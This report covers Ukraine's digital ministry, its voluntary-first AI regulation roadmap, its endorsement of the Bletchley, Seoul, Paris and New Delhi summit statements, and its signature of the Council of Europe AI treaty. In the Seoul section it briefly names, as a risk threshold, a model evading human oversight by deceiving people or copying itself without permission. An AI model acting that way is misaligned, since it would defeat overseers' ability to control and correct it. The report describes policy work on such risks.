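# Ukraine and its Ministry of Digital Transformation at international AI safety summits and in AI treaties

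## The ministry, the summits and the kinds of agreement involved

Ukraine has joined several international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) since November 2023, while fighting a full-scale Russian invasion. It endorsed the statements of four AI summits (Bletchley Park in England, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi) and signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights. The Ministry of Digital Transformation (Mintsyfra) represented the country at Bletchley and Seoul and signed the treaty on its behalf. The summit statements and the treaty do not cover the use of AI in war, which governments have addressed in separate agreements.

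The Bletchley summit dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No Ukrainian company builds such models. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kyiv plans large AI data center with investors* (2026), the country's national language model, a joint project of the ministry and the telecoms operator Kyivstar, should reach the public in January 2027, and the ministry has not yet held the tender for a large AI data centre. What did a country at war seek from these agreements, and what did it take on by joining them?

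### Mintsyfra and its ministers

Mintsyfra dates from 29 August 2019, when Mykhailo Fedorov took office as its first minister, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*. Its main work has been moving public services online, above all through the Diia app, which now has an AI assistant. The current minister, Oksana Ferchuk (2026), reported in *Створюємо технологічне майбутнє під час війни* ("Creating a technological future in wartime") that people had used Diia's services more than 32 million times over 100 days, and that the assistant had helped 3.7 million people. The ministry has also worked for the army. As its head, Fedorov played a key role in the "Army of Drones", a programme that buys and repairs drones and trains their operators, according to The Record's *Ukraine appoints digital chief as defense minister to drive military reform*.

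The ministry took part in AI diplomacy before it was formally responsible for AI policy. In *Government expands Ministry of Digital powers*, dated 6 April 2025, it announced a government resolution that put it in charge of forming policy on robotics, AI and semiconductors. The ministry is also responsible for carrying out that policy and using new technology to strengthen Ukraine's defence, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Advances Toward AI and Chip Policy*. By April 2025 the ministry had been writing the country's AI policy for at least a year and a half, with advice from its own committee of AI experts, but it had no dedicated AI law to enforce.

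Fedorov led Mintsyfra for more than six years, including during the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. *Ukrainian government appoints acting minister of digital transformation* (Muravskyi, 2026) reported that parliament released him on 13 January 2026 and that he became defence minister the next day. His deputy Oleksandr Borniakov became acting minister and was in charge when the New Delhi summit met that February. Fedorov held his new post for six months. In mid-July Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko resigned at President Volodymyr Zelensky's request, which brought down her whole cabinet, and Fedorov published a farewell message the following day. Zelensky had not publicly explained the decision when *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up* (Livingstone, 2026) was published.

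Parliament appointed Ferchuk to head Mintsyfra on 16 July 2026, according to *Rada appoints Deputy Defence Minister Ferchuk to head Digital Transformation Ministry* (2026). She had been deputy defence minister for digital matters for a year, after a career in telecoms, postal logistics and electronic documents. She is the first head of the ministry from outside Fedorov's original team. This may matter a good deal, because the ministry's influence rested largely on Fedorov's political weight and direct access to Zelensky, according to Ekonomichna Pravda's *Кінець епохи Мінцифри* ("The end of the Mintsyfra era"), published the day she was appointed. Borniakov had looked certain to get the permanent job, but his supporters struggled to find the votes while members of parliament attacked the ministry over its digital systems and the gambling market, among other things. The ministry's standing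 in parliament affects whether treaties it signs are ratified, since ratification requires a parliamentary vote, unlike joining a summit statement.

### The roadmap of October 2023

On 6 October 2023, less than four weeks before the Bletchley summit, the ministry published *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), an announcement presenting a plan for regulating AI. Under what officials called a "bottom-up" approach, companies would first get voluntary tools, and parliament would pass a binding law later.

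In its roadmap, *Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні* ("Roadmap for regulating artificial intelligence in Ukraine"), the ministry allotted two to three years to the preparatory stage. During that time companies would test their products against future rules, officials would learn the market and build the capacity to run a regulator, and citizens would learn about the risks. The tools included general and sector-by-sector guidance, voluntary codes of conduct and a labelling scheme. The ministry also planned a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies develop and test products with help from the state, and wanted to adapt HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights. All of this was optional. In *Ukraine's AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*, an article for the Atlantic Council think tank,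 Fedorov promised "no mandatory requirements or penalties" at this stage, arguing that adopting rules quickly is always risky in a fast-moving field.

The next step was a law, which the ministry planned to start drafting in 2024, once the European Union had adopted the AI Act, its regulation on AI. The most demanding provisions would be phased in gradually. The ministry ruled out any standard that contradicted the AI Act and any requirements borrowed from other countries' laws, since Ukraine would eventually have to adopt the Act as a condition of joining the EU. Ukraine therefore went to Bletchley with the substance of its future AI law already settled, and a summit declaration could add little to it.

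The ministry is more likely to have wanted reputation from a summit. The roadmap's goals include building "the brand of Ukraine as a digital nation" in AI and getting Ukrainian companies into global markets, and Fedorov said at the launch that a digital state needs to form an AI "agenda for the world". Joining the leading AI powers at a summit would serve both goals with little effort. This is an inference, though, as the roadmap doesn't mention summits.

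### The White Paper and the case for waiting

The ministry described the plan in more detail in June 2024 in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024), a consultation draft open for comment for three months. American and British aid programmes supported the work. The ministry presented the paper as a proposal and said it was not an official policy document under Ukraine's law on law-making.

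Most of the paper explains how the voluntary tools would work. A company would first answer a set of questions to rate its product's likely effect on human rights as low, medium or high. Products rated medium or high would be the main candidates for the sandbox, where experts would check them against the full range of future requirements. The state could afford to take only some of them, so an online platform would give other companies legal recommendations, which they could carry out themselves or with law firms working partly for free. In a separate labelling scheme, a developer would fill in a web form about its training data, its algorithms and the decisions its system can produce, disclosing as much or as little as it liked, and would get a label to display on its website. The label would certify only that the developer had disclosed information. The ministry counted on companies' concern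 for their reputation to make them follow the codes of conduct, perhaps with periodic reports or quarterly meetings as a check.

Of the ministry's reasons for not legislating at once, the state's lack of capacity was the most closely tied to the war. The ministry argued in the White Paper that an AI law needs a regulator because courts are too slow to stop digital harms such as ongoing discrimination by an AI system. But a regulator needs money, expert staff and legislation to define its powers, and the ministry thought it "extremely unlikely" that Ukraine could find the money and staff in wartime. For comparison, it cited the £10 million that the British government intended to spend just on preparing existing regulators for AI. The ministry called applying the EU's rules as soon as the EU adopted them "virtually impossible".

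The ministry's other reasons would also apply in peacetime. Lawmakers who wrote rules for online commerce or personal data could draw on long experience with shops and paper files, but AI in its present form had no offline predecessor. The ministry thought it "somewhat bold and misguided" to be among the first to regulate and preferred to learn from other countries' mistakes. It also expected fines to achieve little while officials could not track down all the offenders. When the ministry launched the paper with *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (2024), Borniakov warned that "drastic moves" could slow the industry down.

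The argument about courts also counts against delay, because if only a regulator can stop repeated violations in time, Ukrainians go without that protection for as long as the preparatory stage lasts. The ministry more or less conceded this. It wrote that recommendations were no substitute for binding rules but that it had no better tool at the time, and it reminded companies that existing law still applied, including the right to protection from automated decisions with legal consequences. Nor was the public demanding delay. In a Kantar survey that the ministry cited, 45% of respondents thought Ukraine needed an AI law, 14% opposed one and 41% were undecided.

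The ministry gave commercial as well as political reasons for using the AI Act as its model. In a study of Ukraine's AI industry, 125 of 219 companies had their headquarters abroad, and the ministry argued that EU firms would hesitate to build products with Ukrainian partners who did not meet EU rules. It reasoned that Britain and Japan could design their own approach because they had large home markets and no EU accession commitments. At a meeting with Ukraine and Moldova in April 2024, EU officials said that candidates should adopt the Act's rules before joining and have a supervisory body ready, and that the Council of Europe's treaty would not be a substitute. They set no dates for the individual provisions.

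The plan did not cover defence. Fedorov wrote in his foreword that Ukraine should not limit AI products that help it fight. The ministry argued that restrictions in Ukrainian law alone would put the country at a disadvantage against an aggressor that would adopt none. It held that only international humanitarian law could ensure the responsible use of military AI, through a new or updated convention with an effective mechanism for overseeing compliance.

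The ministry had even less leverage over foreign AI models. It proposed voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google, under which Ukrainian civil-society groups would review users' complaints about human rights violations and pass the well-founded ones to the companies for priority treatment. Two groups had agreed in principle to take part. The ministry estimated that four such agreements could cover about 84% of possible violations, because the biggest providers held 84% of the market for generative AI models and platforms. This estimate is shaky because a company's market share may not match its share of violations. Ukraine could ask frontier developers to cooperate but had no AI law to compel them.

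The approach has lasted longer than planned in the roadmap. *Regulation of artificial intelligence* (Kozhukhar and Petrenko, 2026) still described it as the ministry's policy in March 2026. According to Sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework*, a national programme of April 2026 provides for a separate AI law, and drafting has begun. The ministry had originally meant to start drafting in 2024.

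### Summits, declarations and treaties

The AI summits are intergovernmental meetings that companies and researchers also attend. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and others followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. The summits are not based on a treaty. Each host sets the agenda and seeks support for a closing statement, which governments may join or decline. The subject has widened from the safety of frontier AI to the economic and social uses of AI.

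Such a statement is a political declaration, in which governments announce shared views or intentions without creating a legal obligation. Mintsyfra announced on 1 November 2023 that Ukraine had "signed" one, the Bletchley Declaration, but the word has no legal force here. Parliament did not vote on the text, and no court can hold Ukraine to it. A declaration can still have some influence at home, because officials can cite it in support of a policy. The ministry did so in the White Paper, describing its two-stage approach as in line with the Bletchley Declaration. It had published that approach before the summit, so the declaration can hardly have been its source.

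A treaty creates legal obligations, usually in two steps. A state first signs to show that it intends to join, and under the general law of treaties it must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. It consents to be bound when it ratifies, and the obligations begin once the treaty is in force for that state. Ukraine has taken the first step by signing the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, known as the Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Ukrainian involvement in that treaty began before the summits, in a Council of Europe committee that studied the need for AI rules in 2020 and 2021.

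Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, must vote to ratify a treaty like this one, which can take years. Ukraine signed another Council of Europe treaty, the Istanbul Convention on violence against women, in 2011, but parliament did not ratify it until June 2022, four months into the full-scale war.

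## What Ukraine joined at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

A deputy minister represented Ukraine at the first two summits. Governments made their most specific promises at Seoul in 2024. The later texts are looser, and many more countries joined them.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, sets out two tasks on frontier AI for the countries that agreed to it. The first is to identify the risks that concern them all and to build and maintain a shared scientific understanding of them as the models improve. The second is for each country to build "risk-based policies", working with others where appropriate. These would include more openness from companies developing frontier models, ways to measure and test what the models can do, and more expertise inside government.

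The Bletchley Declaration covers the risks of deliberate misuse and loss of human control over AI systems. It expresses most concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI amplifying disinformation, and warns of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It places a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on the developers of the most powerful systems. It also gives countries wide latitude over national policy, recognising that approaches may differ with their circumstances and laws, so Ukraine did not need to change its roadmap to fit.

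Deputy Minister Heorhii Dubynskyi represented Ukraine. According to the ministry's report, *Ukraine signed international declaration on AI safety* (2023), he said that AI can make computer systems much more secure but can also make cyberattacks easier to carry out and more likely to succeed. He said countries therefore needed a balance, regulating the technology "while not stopping its development". His point about cyberattacks was closer to Ukraine's own situation than his call for balance, which almost any delegation could have made, although the published remarks don't mention Russia or the war. The ministry also wrote that one of the main goals was collective agreement on risk-based regulation. That is a generous reading, since governments had each promised their own "policies" and did not commit to regulating.

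Ukrainian reports disagreed on how many countries took part. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine signs intl declaration on safe use of AI* (2023) gave "29 other countries", while the ministry gave a total of 29 governments. The UK government's list has 28 countries, including Ukraine, plus the EU. The ministry's figure is right if the EU counts as a government, and Interfax-Ukraine probably counted Ukraine twice. The original list included China and the United States but not Russia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

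A smaller group met on the summit's second day to discuss testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), it consisted of leaders from the EU and ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States), along with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ukraine had joined the general declaration, which was mostly about these companies' models, but was not part of this group.

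### Seoul, May 2024

Dubynskyi represented Ukraine again at Seoul, where ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Brazil, China and Ireland had joined at Bletchley but are not listed in the Seoul statement. Mexico and New Zealand joined for the first time.

The ministers went into more detail than the Bletchley governments had. They recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models available in their countries. This applies to Ukraine, whose citizens use foreign models, but it had no AI law under which to manage those risks. The ministers also saw a growing role for themselves in promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries, though Ukraine had developed none.

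They also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their two main examples of such risks were a model meaningfully helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and a model evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready before the Paris summit.

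The rest of the statement concerns innovation and inclusion, and much of it is close to what Mintsyfra was already doing. The ministers wanted AI to make public services easier to use and small companies and universities to have better access to AI resources. Dubynskyi's comments were mostly about this side of the agreement. The ministry's announcement, *Ukraine joins global cooperation on safe AI development* (2024), quotes him as calling Ukraine's signature "a clear signal of our commitment to responsible and ethical AI development" and reports him saying that Ukraine was already using AI in its economy. It does not mention thresholds or model testing.

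Ukraine was again outside the smaller group, whose leaders adopted a separate Seoul Declaration on 21 May, the day before the ministers' session. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the leaders supported one another's efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks) and pledged to build networks between these institutes. The annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), names the same ten countries and the EU that had met the companies at Bletchley. The agreement was the basis for a wider network of institutes, and the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* reported plans for the network to meet in San Francisco later that year.

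The ministerial statement did give Ukraine some basis for joining the work. The ministers planned to share good practice and evaluation datasets "as appropriate", through safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", so a country without an institute could in principle take part. They also recognised that tests should allow for different languages and cultures. Ukraine, which is building its own language model, could perhaps have contributed here, for example with tests of how safely foreign models behave in Ukrainian.

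### The seat on the Safety Report's panel

Bletchley also led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on what advanced AI can do, its risks and how to manage them. An interim version appeared in time for Seoul, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project. Governments and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel that reviews the drafts.

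Ukraine's panel member is Oleksii Molchanovskyi, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice, updated in July 2025. He chairs the expert committee that advises Mintsyfra on AI and is director of innovation at the Ukrainian Catholic University, according to the ministry's *AI Committee* page. This gives the ministry a fairly direct link to the report. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) again lists Ukraine, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated panel members.

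The panel has little power. Its members gave "technical feedback only", while the writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, the chair decides the content, including the final wording. Members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries.

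For a small country, the seat may be most useful as a channel for its researchers. In Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), Ireland's member, Ciarán Seoighe of the funding agency Research Ireland, described himself as a conduit for the country's AI experts. Molchanovskyi is well placed to do the same because of the committee he chairs. The subject matter is also relevant to Ukraine. Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence that attackers, including groups associated with states, were using AI in real cyberattacks, the danger Dubynskyi had raised at Bletchley.

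### Paris, February 2025

France and India jointly chaired the third summit, the AI Action Summit, and moved the series away from frontier risks. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has six priorities, all for civil uses of AI. They include wider access to AI, avoiding market concentration, good effects on jobs, and sustainability.

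The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety, in which the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there, and said they would keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity". Those risks matter to Ukraine, a target of Russian disinformation. The statement does not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to have ready for Paris.

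The statement comes with some practical projects, including an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and a platform to support AI in the public interest. Nine countries founded the platform, including Kenya, Chile and Morocco but not Ukraine.

The copy of the Paris summit declaration published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 signatory countries, including Ukraine, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) gave 61 countries, and the French presidency's first release listed Estonia twice and omitted Cambodia. None of the lists names delegates, so it is unclear who represented Ukraine.

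The United States and Britain, two of Ukraine's most important wartime backers, did not sign. Reuters reported that Washington gave no immediate reason, while a spokesperson for the British prime minister said that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. Ukraine signed, as did all 27 EU member states and China. The country may have sided with the EU because it is trying to join, but this is a guess from the list of signatories, and Ukraine may not have deliberately chosen a side.

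### New Delhi, February 2026

By the fourth summit, governments were promising very little. In the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), they mostly "take note of" or "recognize" voluntary projects. These include a charter on spreading access to AI resources, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI, and others on retraining workers and energy-efficient systems. On security, the declaration favours "industry-led voluntary measures" along with technical solutions and suitable policy. It never uses the words "frontier" or "safety".

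The list of endorsers grew after the summit closed. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 88 on 21 February and 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. The Indian ministry's list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. It includes the United States and Britain.

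Ukraine and Russia both endorsed the New Delhi statement. Russia had not joined any of the three earlier texts, so this was the first time the two countries at war had endorsed the same summit statement. As in Paris, the published document names no delegates, so it is unclear whether Borniakov or anyone else from the ministry went.

Ukraine commented most clearly on Russia's place in AI diplomacy a week earlier, at the UN General Assembly. On 12 February the Assembly voted on the 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI, which will publish yearly assessments of the technology's risks and opportunities. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. Ukraine's representative supported the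 panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. He said this person had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, and warned of a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject only that nominee. Ukraine also joined a statement welcoming the panel, which Cyprus delivered for the EU and others.

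Ukraine's conduct in the two cases can be reconciled. A panel member helps write assessments that governments may rely on, whereas endorsing the New Delhi text gave Russia no office and no influence over anyone else. Staying out because of Russia would also have left Ukraine off a list that included nearly all its allies. No Ukrainian official is on record giving this explanation.

### What joining cost and what it brought

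A sceptic could say that Ukraine's signatures mean little because it gave up nothing by joining these non-binding texts. The heaviest responsibilities fall on frontier developers and the governments that host them, and Ukraine hosts no such developers. Even the promise of a risk-based policy required nothing new, because Ukraine's roadmap came before it.

Still, governments do not join these statements automatically. Of the 28 countries on the original Bletchley list, ten are missing from at least one of the three later texts. Ukraine is among the 18 that joined all four. The major powers have been much less consistent:

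| Summit text | Joined by | United States | Britain | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul (ministers), 2024 | 27 countries, EU | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, EU, one UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The absences suggest that some governments saw reason not to sign, as Britain did in Paris. Ukraine's record shows that it wanted to take part each time, but it is weaker evidence of what Ukraine would do if joining had serious drawbacks. The New Delhi endorsement is the weakest evidence of the four, because governments as far apart as those of the United States, Russia and Iran also gave theirs.

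Signing added little to Ukraine's access to shared research, which defenders of the signatures can cite as a benefit along with a voice among allies. Anyone can read the International AI Safety Report for free. The panel seat also lets Ukraine comment on drafts, but it depended more on being invited to Bletchley than on signing. The British government offered seats to the countries it had invited, and Mexico has one although it is not on the declaration's list.

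Ukraine had a voice in the general sessions at Bletchley and Seoul. But at both summits, ten countries and the EU handled the work on model testing and safety institutes without it. A country that depends on foreign models would most want to be heard on these subjects. Ukraine may have been left out more for lack of capacity than for political reasons, given that Mintsyfra doubted it could staff even an ordinary AI regulator in wartime.

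The documented follow-up is modest, and the best example is Molchanovskyi's work on the panel. In its announcements from Bletchley and Seoul, the ministry did not promise a testing programme, research money or a safety institute. The planned regulatory sandbox comes closer to testing, but it would check products against future law. Checking whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control is a different job and needs different specialists.

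The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that Switzerland wants the summit to widen participation in AI, including for developing countries, and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses. The Swiss government had set out its broad plans by August 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). If Ukraine's national language model reaches the public in January as planned, Ferchuk's ministry will have had about five months of experience with it by the summit, which a Ukrainian delegation could draw on in a discussion of testing in smaller languages.

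## The Council of Europe treaty and alignment with European Union rules

Unlike the summit statements, the Framework Convention would place legal obligations on Ukraine. It covers how governments and companies use AI on people, for instance in deciding who gets a benefit or a job, and has no rules specific to frontier models.

### The negotiations

The Council of Europe, which Ukraine joined in 1995, is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence drafted the treaty between 2022 and 2024. The member states negotiated with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Companies, academics and civil-society groups took part as observers. The Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making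 body, adopted the text on 17 May 2024.

As a member state, Ukraine had the right to a seat on the drafting committee, but it is unclear what its delegates did there. The Ministry of Digital Transformation recounted the treaty's history in an explanatory note to its draft AI strategy without mentioning any Ukrainian contribution to the treaty's text.

One of the main disputes was whether the treaty should automatically apply to private companies. The United States and some other countries resisted this, and the negotiators settled on letting each state choose how to deal with companies.

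### What a party has to do

The treaty binds states, which must carry it out through their own laws and policies. Its preamble, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), describes it as a framework that later agreements may supplement, so much of the wording is general. Parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and keep it from undermining democratic institutions. They must also follow seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, non-discrimination, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation.

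The treaty's last principle calls on states to enable supervised testing of AI, which Ukraine already does through Mintsyfra's regulatory sandbox. The sandbox received 90 applications in a year, and 23 experts had audited 15 AI products, according to Judicial and Legal Newspaper's *Ukraine Plans to Integrate AI into Government Bodies by 2030* (2026).

The articles on remedies are more concrete. When an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that someone documents how the system works and is used. Where appropriate, affected people should get enough of this information to contest a decision that relied on the system, and they must be able to complain to a competent authority. States must also try to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. These duties apply only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already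 require remedies, so they mostly make existing rights easier to use.

Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the harm AI systems may do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures should be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe. They should continue while a system is in use and include testing before its release where appropriate. HUDERIA, which Mintsyfra had planned to adapt since 2023, is one way to assess these risks, but the treaty does not require states to use it. Parties must also consider whether some uses of AI call for a ban or a moratorium. The treaty bans none, whereas the AI Act prohibits several practices.

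No court enforces the treaty, and it imposes no fines. Parties report to a conference of all the parties, and each must have one or more independent bodies with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance at home. The oversight requirement may be the hardest for Ukraine to meet, because the ministry has doubts about staffing a regulator in wartime.

### Borniakov's signature and the choice on companies

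Deputy Minister Oleksandr Borniakov signed the treaty in Strasbourg on 15 May 2025, making Ukraine the 16th signatory, according to the Council of Europe (2025). Ukrainian News Agency's *Ukraine joins Council of Europe convention on AI* (2025) reported that the ceremony took place during EuroDIG, a conference on internet governance. The ministry said in a statement quoted by NV (2025) that before introducing AI "it's important to clearly define the rules". It presented the treaty as a set of principles for lawmaking and for AI in the public sector. The treaty's obligations are firmest for the public sector, but it also covers private companies.

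Article 3(1) treats public and private activity differently. Under point (a), the whole treaty applies to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Under point (b), which covers all other private activity, a state must still address the risks, but it declares how it will do so, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can make this declaration when it signs or ratifies the treaty, and can change it later.

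Norway declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead, according to the text in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Ukraine didn't name the measures or explain its choice in the declaration. The choice fits the ministry's plan for a voluntary stage before any AI law, since Norway's option would have required Ukraine to apply the treaty's obligations to companies as soon as the treaty took effect for Ukraine.

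Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to score job applications, and the software gives lower scores to women who have taken time off to raise children. With the treaty in force, Norway would have to apply the duties on risk and remedies to the chain. Someone would have to check the software for discrimination and keep records. A rejected applicant would need enough information to challenge her score and an authority to complain to.

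Ukraine would also have to address the risk of discrimination, but it would have more freedom in how it did so. It might rely on its existing discrimination law, a voluntary code of conduct and the ministry's guidance on using AI in personnel work. The applicant could still go to court, but she might never learn that software had scored her, and without records she would struggle to prove why it had marked her down. If a Ukrainian government agency used the same software to hire staff, the full treaty would apply, even if a contractor ran it.

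Ukraine's measures must be consistent with the treaty's object and purpose, so a code of conduct that companies ignored would probably not qualify. The practical difference from Norway may also shrink if Ukraine adopts the rules of the AI Act, through which the EU declared it would apply the treaty's principles to private actors. The Act treats most recruitment software as high-risk and requires employers to tell applicants when they use it to help make decisions about them. With the same rules, Ukraine's "other appropriate measures" could protect the supermarket's applicant about as well as Norway's approach, so the choice matters mainly in the years before a Ukrainian AI law takes effect.

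In a second declaration, Ukraine excluded Russian-occupied territory from the treaty until the aggression ends and Ukraine regains control of its borders and restores constitutional order in the territory. Ukraine could not enforce the treaty there anyway, but the declaration makes clear that Ukraine does not accept responsibility for how the occupying authorities use AI.

### The treaty's status in December 2026

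The treaty is not in force. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories, but listed only the EU as having ratified. The EU ratified in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), exactly a year after Ukraine signed. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. If four more states had ratified the day after the October list, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027.

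The same list shows no ratification by Ukraine. The ministry's explanatory note said the treaty would take effect once the Verkhovna Rada ratified it, but a Ukrainian vote alone would not be enough. Ukraine could be among the first five parties and help bring the treaty into force, but the ministry does not appear to be in a hurry. It cited the treaty as a reason for writing an AI strategy, yet the accompanying draft plan, *Операційний план заходів з реалізації у 2026-2028 роках Стратегії розвитку штучного інтелекту* (2026) ("Operational plan of measures for implementing the AI development strategy in 2026–2028"), does not include ratification. The government could still send the treaty to parliament separately.

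Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation has announced that the Council of Europe's 2027–2030 action plan for Ukraine includes AI as an official priority for the first time.

### Preparing for the AI Act

The EU has more influence over Ukraine's AI law than the Council of Europe does because Ukraine is seeking EU membership. In March 2026, the European Commission gave Ukraine accession conditions that included aligning this law with EU standards, Sud.ua reported. The treaty and the EU's AI Act overlap, but the Act is far more detailed and applies directly to companies. None of the 27 EU countries has signed the treaty separately, since the EU joined on their behalf. If Ukraine became an EU member, the treaty would apply to it through the EU's ratification, even if the Verkhovna Rada had never voted on it.

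Exports strengthen the ministry's commercial case for following the AI Act. Ukraine has more than 240 AI companies in a market worth nearly $420 million in 2025, and many of them export or plan to, according to European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026). To sell in the EU, they have to comply with the Act whatever Ukrainian law requires. Matching rules at home would spare them a second set of requirements.

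Ukraine is now an observer on the European AI Board, where representatives of EU member states coordinate how they apply the Act. It asked for observer status in March 2025, and the ministry's AI team attended its first high-level meeting on 24 October, as the ministry reported in *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025). The team presented the national language model and the AI assistant in Diia, asked for support with the sandbox and regulatory institutions, and said that Ukraine wanted to join EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. As an observer, Ukraine can speak about the rules it will have to adopt, which is a larger role than it had in the work on model testing at Bletchley and Seoul.

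The Commission also supports the work on Ukrainian law through EU4Digital, a programme for the EU's eastern neighbours. The partnership began in July 2025, and more than 150 people from parliament, business, civil society and several ministries, including defence, attended its first workshop on 7 October, according to the ministry's *AI regulation* (2025). The ministry aimed to adapt the law to EU standards by 2030. By June 2026, a parliamentary committee's working group of more than 100 people had met to prepare a bill, Judicial and Legal Newspaper reported.

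The AI Act is also changing while Ukraine prepares to adopt it. Kozhukhar and Petrenko attributed part of the ministry's gradual approach to uncertainty about the EU's "Omnibus" package for simplifying its rules, and the AI Board discussed simplification at the October meeting. This uncertainty is a fair reason not to copy every provision early, but a weaker reason to delay creating a regulator, which Ukraine will need whatever the final details are.

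### The strategy to 2030

The ministry set out its timetable in a draft strategy, *Стратегія розвитку штучного інтелекту в Україні на період до 2030 року* ("Strategy for the development of artificial intelligence in Ukraine to 2030"), which it opened for comment in March 2026. The June version still had blanks for the date and number of the government's approval. Dev.ua's *"AI Factory", 30,000 specialists and 500 times more powerful calculations* later reported that the Cabinet was preparing to approve the strategy. It is unclear whether the Cabinet has since done so.

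Voluntary tools would remain the main form of regulation until 2028. Between 2028 and 2030, an AI law would take effect and a single digital regulator would start work, with the aim of full compliance with the AI Act. The ministry would base its risk categories on the Act but adapt them to martial law, the use of AI in security and defence, and what the state can afford. It may have to reverse more of these changes before Ukraine joins the EU if it extends them further into civil uses.

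The draft operational plan gives these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Submit an AI bill to the Cabinet | December 2026 |
| Offer at least 20 public services that use AI on the state portal | December 2027 |
| Publish information about the algorithms used in public services | December 2027 |
| Put a voluntary HUDERIA assessment online | December 2027 |
| Submit a bill on the single digital regulator to the Cabinet | June 2028 |
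| Approve national risk categories for AI | December 2028 |

The order is awkward because the AI bill is due 18 months before the bill on the regulator and two years before the risk categories, yet the ministry argued in the White Paper that an AI law needs a regulator to work. Parliament could pass the AI bill early and delay its main provisions, which would fit the plan to phase in obligations. Funding is another weak point, since the ministry wrote in the strategy that the state must find funds and experts for a regulator, but said in the explanatory note that the plan needed no additional money from the budget. It expects to rely on ministries' existing budgets and foreign aid.

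### Speed and safeguards

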